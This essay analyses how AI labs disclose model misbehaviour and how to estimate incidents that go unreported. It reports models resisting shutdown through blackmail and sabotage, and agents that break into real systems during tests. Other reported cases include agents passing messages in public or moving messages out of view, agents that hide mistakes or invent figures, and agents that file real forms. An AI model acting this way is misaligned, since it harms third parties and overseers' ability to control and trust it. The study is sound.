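In May 2025, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page safety report and learned how people may react when a lab publishes its own faults. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) describes a test from the report in which staff placed the model in a fictional company and gave it access to the company's emails. The emails showed that a newer system would soon replace the model and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. When the testers prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences of its situation, it often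 threatened to expose the affair unless the engineer kept it running. In another test, it alerted the authorities that people were using it unethically.

News outlets reported in headlines that the model had "resorted to blackmail". On social media, some people said the results would make users distrust both the model and Anthropic. The engineer and the affair were fictional, and Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model had to choose between blackmail and being shut down. The company also released the model with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model.

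The report would have allowed a fair comparison between Anthropic and its rivals if every lab had run the same tests and published the results. Within days, Palisade Research, an outside group that studies dangerous AI abilities, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. So the lack of similar headlines about OpenAI a week earlier had been a poor reason to think its models were safer.

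Goldman thought the backlash could easily lead other companies to say less about their models. She mentioned that Google had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late and that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report because it did not consider the model a frontier model. But the labs made those decisions in March and April 2025, before the backlash against Anthropic, so they must have had other reasons.

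Labs also faced pressure to publish more. In May OpenAI opened a web page about how it tests its models for dangers. Michael Gerstenhaber, who led Anthropic's AI platform products, told Goldman that Anthropic shared its safety standards partly to push other labs to improve.

Nobody has measured whether the backlash or the competition had more effect. If the backlash discouraged well-run labs from publishing faults, it would also make their records less useful. In the first example, a well-run lab had a 50% chance of publishing a fault and a badly run lab had a 12.5% chance. If criticism lowered the well-run lab's chance to 12.5%, both labs would have a 30% chance of having any fault reported, and an absence of reports would no longer be evidence either way.

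### Disclosure for publicity

A sceptic might answer that labs choose which faults to admit. A story about a model clever enough to blackmail an engineer makes the model look capable as well as dangerous, and a 120-page report makes a company look conscientious. A lab could publish many such reports while concealing how it treats its staff. If badly run labs also publish reports for good publicity, disclosure is weaker evidence of good conduct. In the table above, a disclosure raised the probability of good conduct to 80%. If the publicity motive increased the badly run lab's chance of publishing from 12.5% to 40%, that probability would rise only to 56%.

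Labs describe their own conduct generously. Meta said that publishing material about its models' abilities and limits met its White House commitment to share information. Wang and colleagues disagreed, because they gave points only for sharing beyond what was already public. Salesforce, a software company, took credit for a scheme that pays people to report security flaws, but did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems.

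The sceptic's argument is stronger for some disclosures than for others. A lab gets little good publicity from admitting that it broke a promise, or from describing an accident that nobody outside knew about. A badly run lab would have more reason to avoid such admissions, so they are better evidence of good conduct than a dramatic test result. The blackmail report falls between the two. It reduced trust in Anthropic somewhat, but it described a fictional scenario in which nobody came to harm, and it contained no accusation against anyone at the company.

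A lab that decides in advance what to publish has less room to select its evidence. If it always releases the results of the same tests, readers can see when one is missing and ask why, much as Grossman and Milgrom's buyers would. Promises can work the same way. Anthropic has a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each, and Wang and colleagues recommend that other labs do something similar. They point out that the page doesn't prove that Anthropic has met the commitments. But it does make a breach easier to spot, which a lab planning to break its promises would probably want to avoid.

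## What did the test breaches of 2026 show about labs with clean records?

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI models got into real organisations' systems during security tests. At the start of July the public had heard of none of these breaches, although Anthropic's dated back to April and Google's to May. By late September OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all confirmed at least one. Outsiders can therefore compare each lab's public record at the time with what had already happened, which is rarely possible with events inside a lab.

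The first news came from a victim, Hugging Face, which announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that a security alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to investigate. They linked the attack to the company's own models the next day, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

That announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began the review on 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day. They reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had got into real systems. All six involved Irregular, an outside firm that tests models' hacking ability for several labs. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

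Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had done something similar, and OpenAI (2026) published the case on 4 August. Meta confirmed its own breach on 5 August, after the news site The Information found out about it. Google said nothing until the Wall Street Journal approached it, and confirmed three breaches on 18 September. Yet Irregular had notified all the relevant labs in late July, according to a spokesperson cited in *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing* (Sabin, 2026).

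The table also includes incidents that came out by other routes.

| Lab and incident | When it happened | When the lab knew | When the public knew | Who brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July | 20 July, though a team saw warning signs in late May | 21 July | OpenAI, after Hugging Face reported an attack |
| Anthropic, Irregular's tests | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
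| OpenAI, Irregular's tests | Before 29 July | 29 July | 4 August | OpenAI |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, British government tests | 25–28 July | 3 August at OpenAI | 4 August | The AI Security Institute |
| Meta, Irregular's tests | Before August | Late July | 5 August | The press |
| OpenAI, wikis and other sites | From May | Unclear | 4 September | Outside researchers |
| OpenAI, RubyGems | May | Unclear | September | Outside researchers |
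| Google, Irregular's tests | May | Late July | 18 September | The press |
| OpenAI, Wikimedia | From May | Unclear | October | The Wikimedia Foundation |
| Anthropic, government websites | May and August | By 9 October | 9 October | Anthropic, though the press identified the sites |

The four labs' confirmations were linked, so they are closer to one discovery than to four. Hugging Face noticed an attack, OpenAI traced it to its own models, Anthropic searched its records because of OpenAI, and Irregular went back through its logs after working with a customer, presumably Anthropic. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, Anthropic, Meta and Google might all still have had clean records on this point in September. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. The four confirmations are therefore a poor guide to how often news of a breach gets out.

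OpenAI and Anthropic each told the public within a week of making the connection. Anthropic's announcement is somewhat better evidence of openness, because nobody outside the company had noticed its incidents, whereas Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI's announcement. But Anthropic had already begun telling the affected organisations, and any of them could have gone to the press. Anthropic also stood to gain from its announcement, which listed several ways its incidents compared well with OpenAI's.

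### Three reasons for a blank record

A lab may have no reported breaches because none happened, nobody looked for them, or the lab knew of them and didn't disclose them, and the public record is the same in all three cases.

Between April and July, Anthropic had no reported breaches because nobody had looked for them in the transcripts, which the company had all along. But only six of the 141,006 runs were affected, so a casual check would probably have found nothing. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 4% chance of including any of the six, and even a random tenth of the runs would have missed all six more than half the time. If Anthropic's staff had spot-checked their tests by June, they could probably have said truthfully that they had done so and knew of no breaches.

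A lab can be at fault for failing to notice misconduct, even if it honestly didn't know about it. Anthropic accepted that it and Irregular could have monitored the tests as they ran and reviewed the logs more thoroughly. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, said she was "taken aback by how long it took them" to detect the behaviour (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*).

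OpenAI's case before July is harder to classify. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know about the messages, and the company soon restarted its tests. Within days, the agents had broken into Hugging Face. So some people at OpenAI knew something was wrong, but those who could have stopped the tests or warned anyone apparently didn't. Outsiders know this only because OpenAI published it, five weeks after first admitting its part in the attack.

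Google knew about its breaches and said nothing for about seven weeks. 凤凰网's *Gemini入侵三家公司，谷歌为何数月后才披露？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Wall Street Journal's story, puts Irregular's warning to Google in May, which would make the silence about four months. But The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) gives the end of July, which agrees with Irregular's statement. July is also more plausible because, according to Anthropic, neither it nor Irregular knew about the fault in the tests until Anthropic's review, so Irregular is very unlikely to have warned Google about it in May.

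The four labs include no example of a record that was blank because nothing had happened. News coverage could not have supplied one, because reporters don't write stories about labs whose tests went as planned. The public can now explain a lab's silence only where somebody later disclosed what had happened. Readers who learn about silence only from such stories will conclude that a quiet lab is always hiding something. To find out how often a blank record was deserved, they would need a list of every lab that ran these tests, including those without breaches.

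### Google's reasons

Google told the Wall Street Journal that the breaches did not warrant public disclosure. It said its model had not harmed the three companies and had ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real, according to the extract in Willison's *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) reports that Google attributed the episode to "mistaken identity" and did not consider it misalignment, meaning a model acting against people's intentions. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that "the model acted appropriately".

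This argument has some merit. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini took no information from the companies, and Adkins said her team had contacted them. An incident is not in itself misconduct, and Google could not have concealed harm if there was none. Google's comparison of Gemini with an ethical hacker is less convincing, because ethical hackers look for security flaws in companies that have invited them, whereas Gemini reached these companies by mistake.

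Anthropic also thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, but it published them. Google could reasonably say that its own case was milder, because one of Anthropic's models carried on after recognising that its target was real, and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. But under Google's standard, the lab decides in private whether a breach was harmless, so outsiders can't tell a lab that has had only harmless breaches from one that judges itself leniently. Kai Chen, who leads alignment work at OpenAI, told the Wall Street Journal that a finding could be worth sharing even if it had caused no harm and revealed no broader pattern, according to 凤凰网.

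Google's silence also misled people about how it compared with its rivals. When Meta confirmed its breach on 5 August, Willison joked that Gemini "really needs to catch up on accidentally cyberattacking other companies". Google had known for about a week that Gemini had already done this.

The British government's AI Security Institute was much quicker to disclose what it found. It detected unauthorised activity in its own tests on 28 July, told OpenAI on 3 August and informed the public the next day. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reports that the Institute had documented 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Institute said the attempts had failed and, as far as it knew, had done no real-world harm. By Google's standard, that might have been a reason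 not to publish. Irregular, whose customers are the labs, let them comment first. If the Institute had run the tests in which Gemini misbehaved, the public would probably have heard about them in August.

### What a reader could have inferred on 17 September

The day before Google's confirmation, readers could already have known that three of its rivals had had breaches in Irregular's tests. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, said that the company worked with "the world's top frontier AI labs". It also said that the real target was easy for most of the leading models to break into once they had mistaken it for part of the test. Irregular did not name its customers, and Google had not yet said whether its models were affected.

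Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that Google used the same tests, and an 80% chance that a lab using them had a breach. The probability of a breach at Google is then 56%. Outsiders identified the three known customers through their breaches, and might never have heard of a customer without one. The fact that all three had breaches therefore doesn't justify raising the 80% to 100%.

The reader then has to allow for Google's silence. If Google had had a breach, there was perhaps an even chance that the news would have come out by 17 September. On that assumption, the silence lowers the probability of a breach from 56% to 39%. A reader who trusted Google or the press more, and put the chance of hearing about a breach at 80%, would have lowered the probability to 20%.

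Irregular's post could have made the same reader much too confident. The firm began by explaining that it had timed its report to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". Taken literally, this meant that a lab that hadn't commented hadn't been affected. Suppose the reader thought Irregular was certain to write this if every affected customer had commented, and had a one in four chance of writing it otherwise. The reader's probability of a breach at Google would then have fallen to 14%.

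| What the reader takes into account | Probability of a breach at Google |
|---|---|
| Rivals' breaches in Irregular's tests | 56% |
| Google's silence as well | 39% |
| The phrase "all relevant customers" as well | 14% |

Further down in the same post, Irregular says it timed publication to let "some of the relevant parties" finish their disclosures. A reader who noticed the change from "all" to "some" would have had good reason to stay near 39%. Irregular may not have counted Google's case when it wrote the opening, but it later confirmed to Sabin that the case involved the same security issues as the others. A firm that owes its customers confidentiality may also find it hard to be exact about which of them have kept quiet.

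The reader could also have guessed that Google knew about any breach it had had, because OpenAI wrote on 4 August that Irregular had communicated about related incidents involving other labs. So the 39% was roughly the probability that Google had had a breach and was choosing not to mention it. That was too low to justify accusing Google, but high enough that its clean record was a poor reason to rank it above OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta.

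No such breach had been publicly reported at Google by 1 July or by 17 September. In July the lack of reports was almost worthless as evidence, because hardly anyone was looking for these breaches and the public would have heard nothing either way. By September Irregular had told the affected labs and reporters were asking questions, so the lack of reports was better evidence that nothing had happened. But the breaches at rival labs also gave reason to think a breach at Google was much more likely than it had seemed in July. In this example, that increase was larger than the reduction from the lack of reports, so the estimated probability of a breach at Google was higher in September than in July.

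### The incidents OpenAI had not mentioned

By the end of August, OpenAI looked unusually open. On 20 July, it volunteered in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that a model built for long tasks had failed in new ways during internal use, and that the company had paused staff access. It admitted to the Hugging Face attack the next day and published a full technical report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation at the same time.

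Nine days later, the Nightingale Collective, a group of outside researchers that included Sydney Von Arx and Spencer Kitts, announced that it had found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki. The agents had been using the wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, to exchange messages. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode.

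Other people then started looking. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by 9 September researchers had identified at least 12 more websites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had taken unauthorised actions. One was a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, where the agents had made nearly 30 edits between May and July. The report on RubyGems followed. In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, investigated its own sites and found edits, heavy traffic and some failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool.

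A frank account of one incident is weak evidence that a lab has had no others. A reader of OpenAI's long August report might have assumed that a company willing to publish so much about Hugging Face would also have mentioned the wiki. It is unclear when OpenAI's staff learned of each episode, and they may not have known about all of them. But when the company acknowledged that it had not disclosed the wiki, it did not claim to have been unaware of it.

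OpenAI's agents had also left messages on public pages, which is partly why OpenAI's list grew so long that month. Gemini left nothing comparable in public. If Google's agents had done the same things on a private server, the Nightingale Collective could not have found out. The difference between the two companies' records in early September therefore partly reflects where their models misbehaved.

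On 17 September OpenAI released a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, along with its first six reports. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, quotes the company's admission that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". The reports covered:

- a model in training that left notes, on 27 occasions, telling itself to ignore its normal constraints and not to be subservient
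- a model that left itself notes about concealing mistakes, including an instruction to be transparent only if asked
- a model that invented earnings figures for a Californian county after using exposed credentials without permission
- a model that uploaded a file so that it could cite it as a source
- agents that used an internal software store as a message board
- agents that shared files through public websites after they had been told to use only local ones.

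Forlini judged none of these to be as serious as the Hugging Face attack. The earliest example of the invented citation dated from October 2025, more than ten months before OpenAI reported that behaviour.

OpenAI deserves less credit for the framework because it promised it in response to the wiki report. The framework is also voluntary, so the company can still choose not to disclose an incident. But several of the six reports describe what models wrote in training logs, which outsiders could not see, and OpenAI would have risked little by leaving those reports out. They are therefore better evidence of openness than its admission about the wiki, which it made only after the researchers had published.

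### Anthropic's agents and the visa forms

Anthropic's July review did not find everything either. *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) describes a further report, published on 9 October, in which the company revealed that its agents had meddled with government websites during testing. Anthropic did not name the sites. *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes the New York Times, which reported that the agents had filled out visa applications on the State Department's website and sent Philadelphia's police a fake tip about a homicide.

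One of the 20 visa applications dated from May and the other 19 from August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The State Department had processed none of them. The May application predated the July review but may have been outside its scope, because the review covered cybersecurity tests and the agents filed the applications after practice websites failed to load. A reader who took the review as evidence that all of Anthropic's testing was free of problems would have been wrong.

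The August applications are more awkward for Anthropic. On 30 July it had said it would expand its monitoring of test transcripts, and within weeks its agents were submitting forms to a government department. The new monitoring may have caught them. Anthropic disclosed the matter itself, but the public learned the department's name from two people who spoke to the New York Times. By early December the company had revised its evaluation process.

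The reports had political consequences. According to *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026), the White House's new AI task force told companies that disclosing unauthorised behaviour by agents was "not optional".

### Labs with no reported breach

xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese labs do not appear among the culprits in Willison's running list of such incidents, whose latest entry in late November was from 10 October. Their records could be blank for any of the three reasons.

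Labs with clean records may have run fewer tests in which a breach could occur. If breaches occurred at the rate Anthropic found, a lab with 2,000 similar test runs would have had an 8% chance of at least one affected run, compared with more than 99% for a lab with 141,006. A lab that hardly tests its models for hacking ability would then have a clean record because it had neglected a precaution. It would also have had little reason to hire Irregular, so nobody would have sent it a warning in late July.

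A clean record at Microsoft or Amazon is probably a little more reassuring than one at a Chinese lab. American reporters have been asking the large American companies about these incidents since August, which is how they learned of the ones at Meta and Google. News of Google's breaches appeared on a Chinese site within two days, but a breach at DeepSeek would first have to come out in China. Even for the American companies the reassurance is slight, because Google stayed silent for seven weeks while the same reporters were asking.

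Anthropic encouraged other labs to review their own tests. A lab that did so and found nothing could publish how many runs it checked and how it checked them. That would be much stronger evidence than an absence of reported breaches, because it would largely rule out the possibility that nobody had looked, and a lab that knew of a breach would have to lie to hide it, not just keep quiet.

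## How much stays hidden, and can the count be corrected?

If outsiders knew what share of misconduct usually comes to light, they could estimate how much a lab's record leaves out. Nobody has measured that share for AI labs. Researchers have measured it for corporate fraud and for harm to hospital patients, in both cases by comparing the ordinary record with the results of a much more thorough search.

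### Fraud at Arthur Andersen's clients

Arthur Andersen was one of the five biggest accounting firms in America until its client Enron, an energy company, collapsed in a fraud scandal in late 2001. Andersen soon collapsed too, and its other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check the old accounts carefully. Reporters and short sellers, who are investors that profit when a share price falls, were also looking for similar fraud at these companies. Andersen had audited about a fifth of America's large listed companies, so the extra scrutiny fell on hundreds of firms that had nothing to do with Enron.

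Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, treated this as an experiment, comparing 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets of more than $750 million. They counted only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so the scrutiny could expose it but could not have deterred it.

Suppose fraud was equally common in both groups, and all of it came out at Andersen's former clients. The share of those clients caught would then equal the true rate of fraud, and a simple division gives the chance that fraud comes out in normal times:

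detection probability = share caught among other companies / share caught among former Andersen clients

Restatements, in which a company corrects its published accounts, provide the most cases. The study's totals imply that, excluding clerical errors, 51 of the 353 former Andersen clients (14.4%) had to restate, compared with 117 of the other 2,404 companies (4.9%). Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives 0.34. The same calculation gives 0.29 for fraud that auditors exposed (based on only 21 cases), 0.47 for securities fraud lawsuits, and 0.52 for enforcement actions by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator.

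Dyck and colleagues trust restatements and auditor-exposed fraud most, because new auditors were best placed to catch those. Together these give a detection probability of 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. In an average year, 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later led to a lawsuit. Dividing by 0.33 suggests that about 10% were committing securities fraud, including fraud that was never detected.

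The researchers used eight measures to check whether Andersen's clients were already more dishonest than other companies in 1998–2000, and found no sign that they were. They also repeated the comparison for misconduct discovered in 2004–2006, when scrutiny had eased, and the two groups no longer differed significantly.

It is harder to believe that all fraud came out at the former clients. If some stayed hidden, fraud was more common than the study estimates and the normal chance of detection was lower, so one third is an upper limit. A draft of *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014) put the detected share at one quarter rather than one third. And because the companies settled the lawsuits out of court, some of what the study counts as fraud may have been weak accusations that they paid to end.

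### Harm missing from hospital reports

American hospitals that treat patients under Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, must track medical errors and harm to patients. They rely heavily on incident reports from staff. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, a 2012 study by the American health department's watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General, examined how much harm those reports captured.

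According to *US hospital incident reporting systems do not capture most adverse events* (Roehr, 2012), the inspectors began with a random sample of 780 Medicare patients. In an earlier study, doctors had reviewed these patients' medical records and identified harm caused by their care, whether or not anyone had made a mistake. The inspectors then asked the hospitals for any incident reports about the same events.

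Staff had reported an estimated 14% of the events. Administrators explained that staff had not considered another 61% reportable. The remaining 25% were kinds of events that staff commonly reported but had not reported this time.

The HHS Office of Inspector General found that all 189 hospitals in the survey had a reporting system, and that managers relied on these systems while admitting they were incomplete. Accreditors examined how a hospital collected its reports only if something else pointed to a problem, so a hospital could keep its accreditation even if it had recorded almost no events. Of the 40 events that staff reported, 28 led to an investigation and five to a change of policy.

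The doctors would also have missed harm that left no trace in the medical records, so the 14% figure, like the one for fraud, is probably too high.

### What carries over to AI labs

In both fields, ordinary records missed most of what went wrong, even though the law required companies to publish honest accounts and hospitals to track harm. AI labs have only recently had comparable duties, and only for some incidents, so the public probably hasn't heard about most of what goes wrong inside them.

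The figures don't transfer to AI labs. Fraud at a listed company, unlike a broken promise inside a lab, leaves traces in accounts that auditors and investors read. The people who could expose misconduct also differ. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, found that exposing fraud depended more on employees, the media and industry regulators than on investors, auditors and the SEC. People were more likely to come forward if they had access to information or stood to earn a reward. Staff at AI labs have that access, but California's SB 53 protects some of those who speak up without offering them a reward, and AI has few specialised regulators.

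Obscurity protected some kinds of corporate misconduct more than others. When Dyck and colleagues repeated their comparison with smaller companies, the detection probability for securities lawsuits fell from 0.47 to 0.29. They explain that fraud at a large company always attracts lawyers because the company can pay, while a small one may not be worth suing. Restatements don't depend on a lawyer's interest, and their detection probability was higher for smaller companies, at 0.42 compared with 0.34 for large ones. Obscurity probably protects an AI lab unevenly too, mostly by hiding misconduct that comes to light only if an outsider thinks it worth pursuing.

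The hospital figure covers only the step from an event to an internal report, and a lab's internal reports would still have to become public. If staff reported 14% of incidents internally and a third of those reports became public, the public would hear of fewer than 5% of incidents. The hospital study also shows how harm can go unrecorded without a cover-up, because staff didn't consider most of the unreported events reportable. Google made a similar judgement about its test breaches in 2026, but did so knowingly.

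After the Hugging Face attack, as after Enron, a scandal at one company led people to examine others. But reporters and labs began looking almost everywhere at once, so there was no group of labs under normal scrutiny to use as a comparison. Even if there had been one, there are too few labs to check whether it had behaved like the rest beforehand.

The closest measurement in AI is of cheating by models, not misconduct by labs. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of hacking challenges and individually audited 1,518 records of their attempts. When the models had no instruction against cheating, 37.1% of their passes involved it, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. An earlier audit of such challenges had found cheating in 3.4% of passes. If both audits had covered the same attempts, the earlier one would have caught about one case in eleven.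 This isn't a true detection rate, because the models and conditions may have differed, but it suggests how much a quick audit can miss.

### Dividing by the detection probability

The simplest way to correct a lab's record is the one Dyck and colleagues used for fraud. It divides the number of reports by the detection probability, d:

estimated acts = reports / d

Suppose a famous lab has 10 reported acts of misconduct and a d of 0.5, while an obscure lab has 2 reported acts and a d of 0.05. The formula gives about 20 acts at the famous lab and about 40 at the obscure one, so the obscure lab would have the worse conduct despite having a fifth as many reports.

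The method's weakest assumption is that somebody knows d. If d at the obscure lab were 0.1 instead of 0.05, the two labs' estimated totals would be equal, and if it were 0.2, the obscure lab's total would be half the famous lab's. No outsider could tell these values apart. A small d also magnifies errors, so at 0.05, one false accusation against the obscure lab adds 20 acts that never happened to its total.

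Chance also makes the corrected count uncertain, even if d is exactly right. By the usual 95% standard, two reports at a d of 0.05 are compatible with six to about 140 acts, and ten reports at a d of 0.5 are compatible with 13 to 32. So the correction is a good reason not to call the obscure lab better behaved, but it falls well short of showing that the lab behaved worse.

The formula is useless for a lab with no reports, because zero divided by any d is still zero. Asking how many acts could have stayed hidden is more informative. If d is 0.05 and each act comes out independently of the others, a lab that committed 58 acts would still have no reports about one time in twenty. If d is 0.5, a lab that committed just four acts would have no reports only one time in sixteen.

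### When a search finds nothing

Doctors face the same problem when a new treatment has harmed none of the patients who have tried it so far. In a 1983 article in a medical journal, James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained a shortcut that people now call the rule of three. Suppose an event has probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never happens is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The rule looks for the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance. For large n, that value is close to 3 divided by n:

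95% upper bound on the rate ≈ 3 / n

If the people checking the trials would recognise only a share d of the events, the bound becomes 3 / (nd).

Suppose a lab reviews 10,000 test runs and finds that its models never got into a real organisation's systems. The 95% upper bound on the true rate is 3 in 10,000, or about 1 in 3,300. Anthropic's review found breaches in about 1 in 23,500 runs, far below that bound, so the lab could not rule out that its models do this as often as Anthropic's. At Anthropic's rate, 10,000 runs would contain no breach about 65% of the time. To exclude that rate, the lab would need to review about 70,500 runs and find no breaches, or 141,000 if its reviewers would spot only half of them.

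The rule's weakest assumption is that every trial is independent and carries the same risk. Anthropic's affected runs all came from tests involving one outside firm, so the risk was concentrated there. A lab could run thousands of tests on sound set-ups and learn nothing about a faulty one. If its 10,000 runs used only 100 set-ups, and each set-up either lets models out or doesn't, the lab has closer to 100 trials. It could then conclude only that probably fewer than about 3% of its set-ups were faulty.

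The rule also applies to promises, and a short list of kept promises proves little. A lab that has kept all of 40 promises could still break about 7% of the promises it makes. The rule is too rough to use with only four promises, but the exact calculation gives an upper bound of 53%. A lab that broke promises half the time would still keep four in a row one time in sixteen.

### Comparing two lists

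Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and fishing again. If a fifth of the marked fish turn up in the second catch, that catch probably contains about a fifth of all the fish. The method, capture-recapture, also works with two lists of incidents:

estimated total = length of list A × length of list B / number on both lists

Suppose one list has 60 incidents, another has 40, and 12 appear on both. The second list includes 12 of the 60 on the first, or one in five. If it also includes one in five of the incidents missing from the first, its 40 incidents are a fifth of the total, so the total is 200. Together the two lists contain 88 different incidents, so 112 are on neither.

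This calculation has the advantage of needing no estimate of d, but it assumes that being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. That assumption probably doesn't hold for lists of AI incidents. People who compile lists from the same newspapers pick up the same stories, so the overlap is too large and the estimated total too small. If shared newspapers raised the overlap in the example from 12 to 24, the estimate would fall to 100. That would put only 24 incidents on neither list, when the real number was 124. If both lists contain only newspaper stories, the method estimates how many incidents the newspapers covered, however many others there were.

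The AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and AIAAIC all draw largely on published reports, so no two of them make a good pair. A better partner would be Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, which collects 3,607 user complaints about AI agents from places such as GitHub, a site for sharing software, and the forum Hacker News. Its compilers also collect records from the AI Incident Database but leave them out of the published figures, which helps keep the two lists separate. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is much shorter, with 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions.

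Comparing these lists as they stand would still give a bad estimate, because they cover different things. The compilers of the user reports rated 79% of them as causing negligible or minor harm, while the AI Incident Database is for events that caused harm or nearly did. Few complaints about a deleted file would qualify. The lists would therefore overlap very little, however thorough their compilers were, and this would greatly inflate the estimated total. A fairer attempt would keep only the events that meet both lists' definitions, perhaps starting with the 121 user reports rated severe, and then match them by hand. Nobody has verified the user reports, so some of those without a match might describe events that never happened.

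Capture-recapture can't be used to estimate the number of incidents that had no chance of appearing on either list, even if the lists are independent. Users can complain about an agent that wrecks their files, for example, but they can't see what an unreleased model writes in a lab's training logs. For the same reason, the method helps little with misconduct by a lab's managers, which rarely reaches any list.

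### Comparing inspectors

Jonathan Feinstein, an economist, faced a similar problem when he studied safety inspections at American nuclear power plants in the 1980s. An inspector's report contains a violation only if the plant broke a rule and the inspector caught it. A clean report can therefore mean a safe plant or a poor inspector. Feinstein's approach, which he called detection-controlled estimation, separates the two possibilities:

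probability of a recorded violation = probability of a violation × probability that the inspector detects it

Feinstein let the probability of a violation depend on the plant and the probability of detection depend on the inspector, and estimated both from the same records. This works because several inspectors visit similar plants. If one keeps finding more violations than the others, the inspector is probably the reason. He found that inspectors differed considerably in how much they detected.

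Suppose an agency assigns similar plants to two inspectors at random. One records violations at 30% of the plants and the other at 15%. The second inspector must be catching about half as much as the first. If the first catches everything, 30% of the plants are breaking the rules. If the first misses half of the plants that break the rules, the true figure is 60%. Comparing the inspectors doesn't settle which is right, so the method has to assume a mathematical form for the probability of a violation and for the probability of detecting one. The overall estimate can depend heavily on that choice.

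In the Andersen study, the firm's former clients in effect got the strict inspector, and the researchers assumed that this inspector caught everything. Dyck and colleagues also mention several earlier studies that used statistical models to separate committing fraud from being caught.

The weakest assumption in Feinstein's method is that something affects detection without affecting conduct. Randomly assigning inspectors would guarantee this, as long as plants don't know which inspector is coming. Press attention doesn't meet this condition for AI labs, because companies seem to behave better when a local newspaper covers them. Where a lab's researchers live might work better, since it affects who hears the gossip and probably has little effect on managers' honesty. But half a dozen labs are far too few to estimate such a model. A single lab could apply the idea to its own tests by giving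 randomly chosen logs to two teams of reviewers and comparing how many problems each finds.

### Putting every lab's models through the same test

All four corrections try to repair an unevenly compiled record. Testers can avoid much of that unevenness by giving every lab's models the same tasks and checking the results in the same way. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) points out that most public data on the safety of AI models come from the developers' own tests. Each developer chooses what to publish.

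On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of results. One of its 17 tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. Twenty models have taken this test. Each model works through 25 scenarios, and its score is the average share of runs in which it cheated. Gray Swan keeps the tasks private to keep them out of developers' training data.

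Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring system and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

The table sets some of the scores beside matters from each lab's public record.

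| Lab | Share of runs with cheating | From the public record |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1% | The Hugging Face attack, agents' undisclosed activity on public websites, the exit agreements |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 4.1% each, Claude Opus 5 14.1% | Breaches during tests, the visa applications, secret non-disparagement agreements |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 models 8.0% to 19.5%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% | Three breaches that Google kept quiet about, a late safety report |
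| xAI | Grok 4.7 50.9% | Sexualised images of real people, but no reported test breach |

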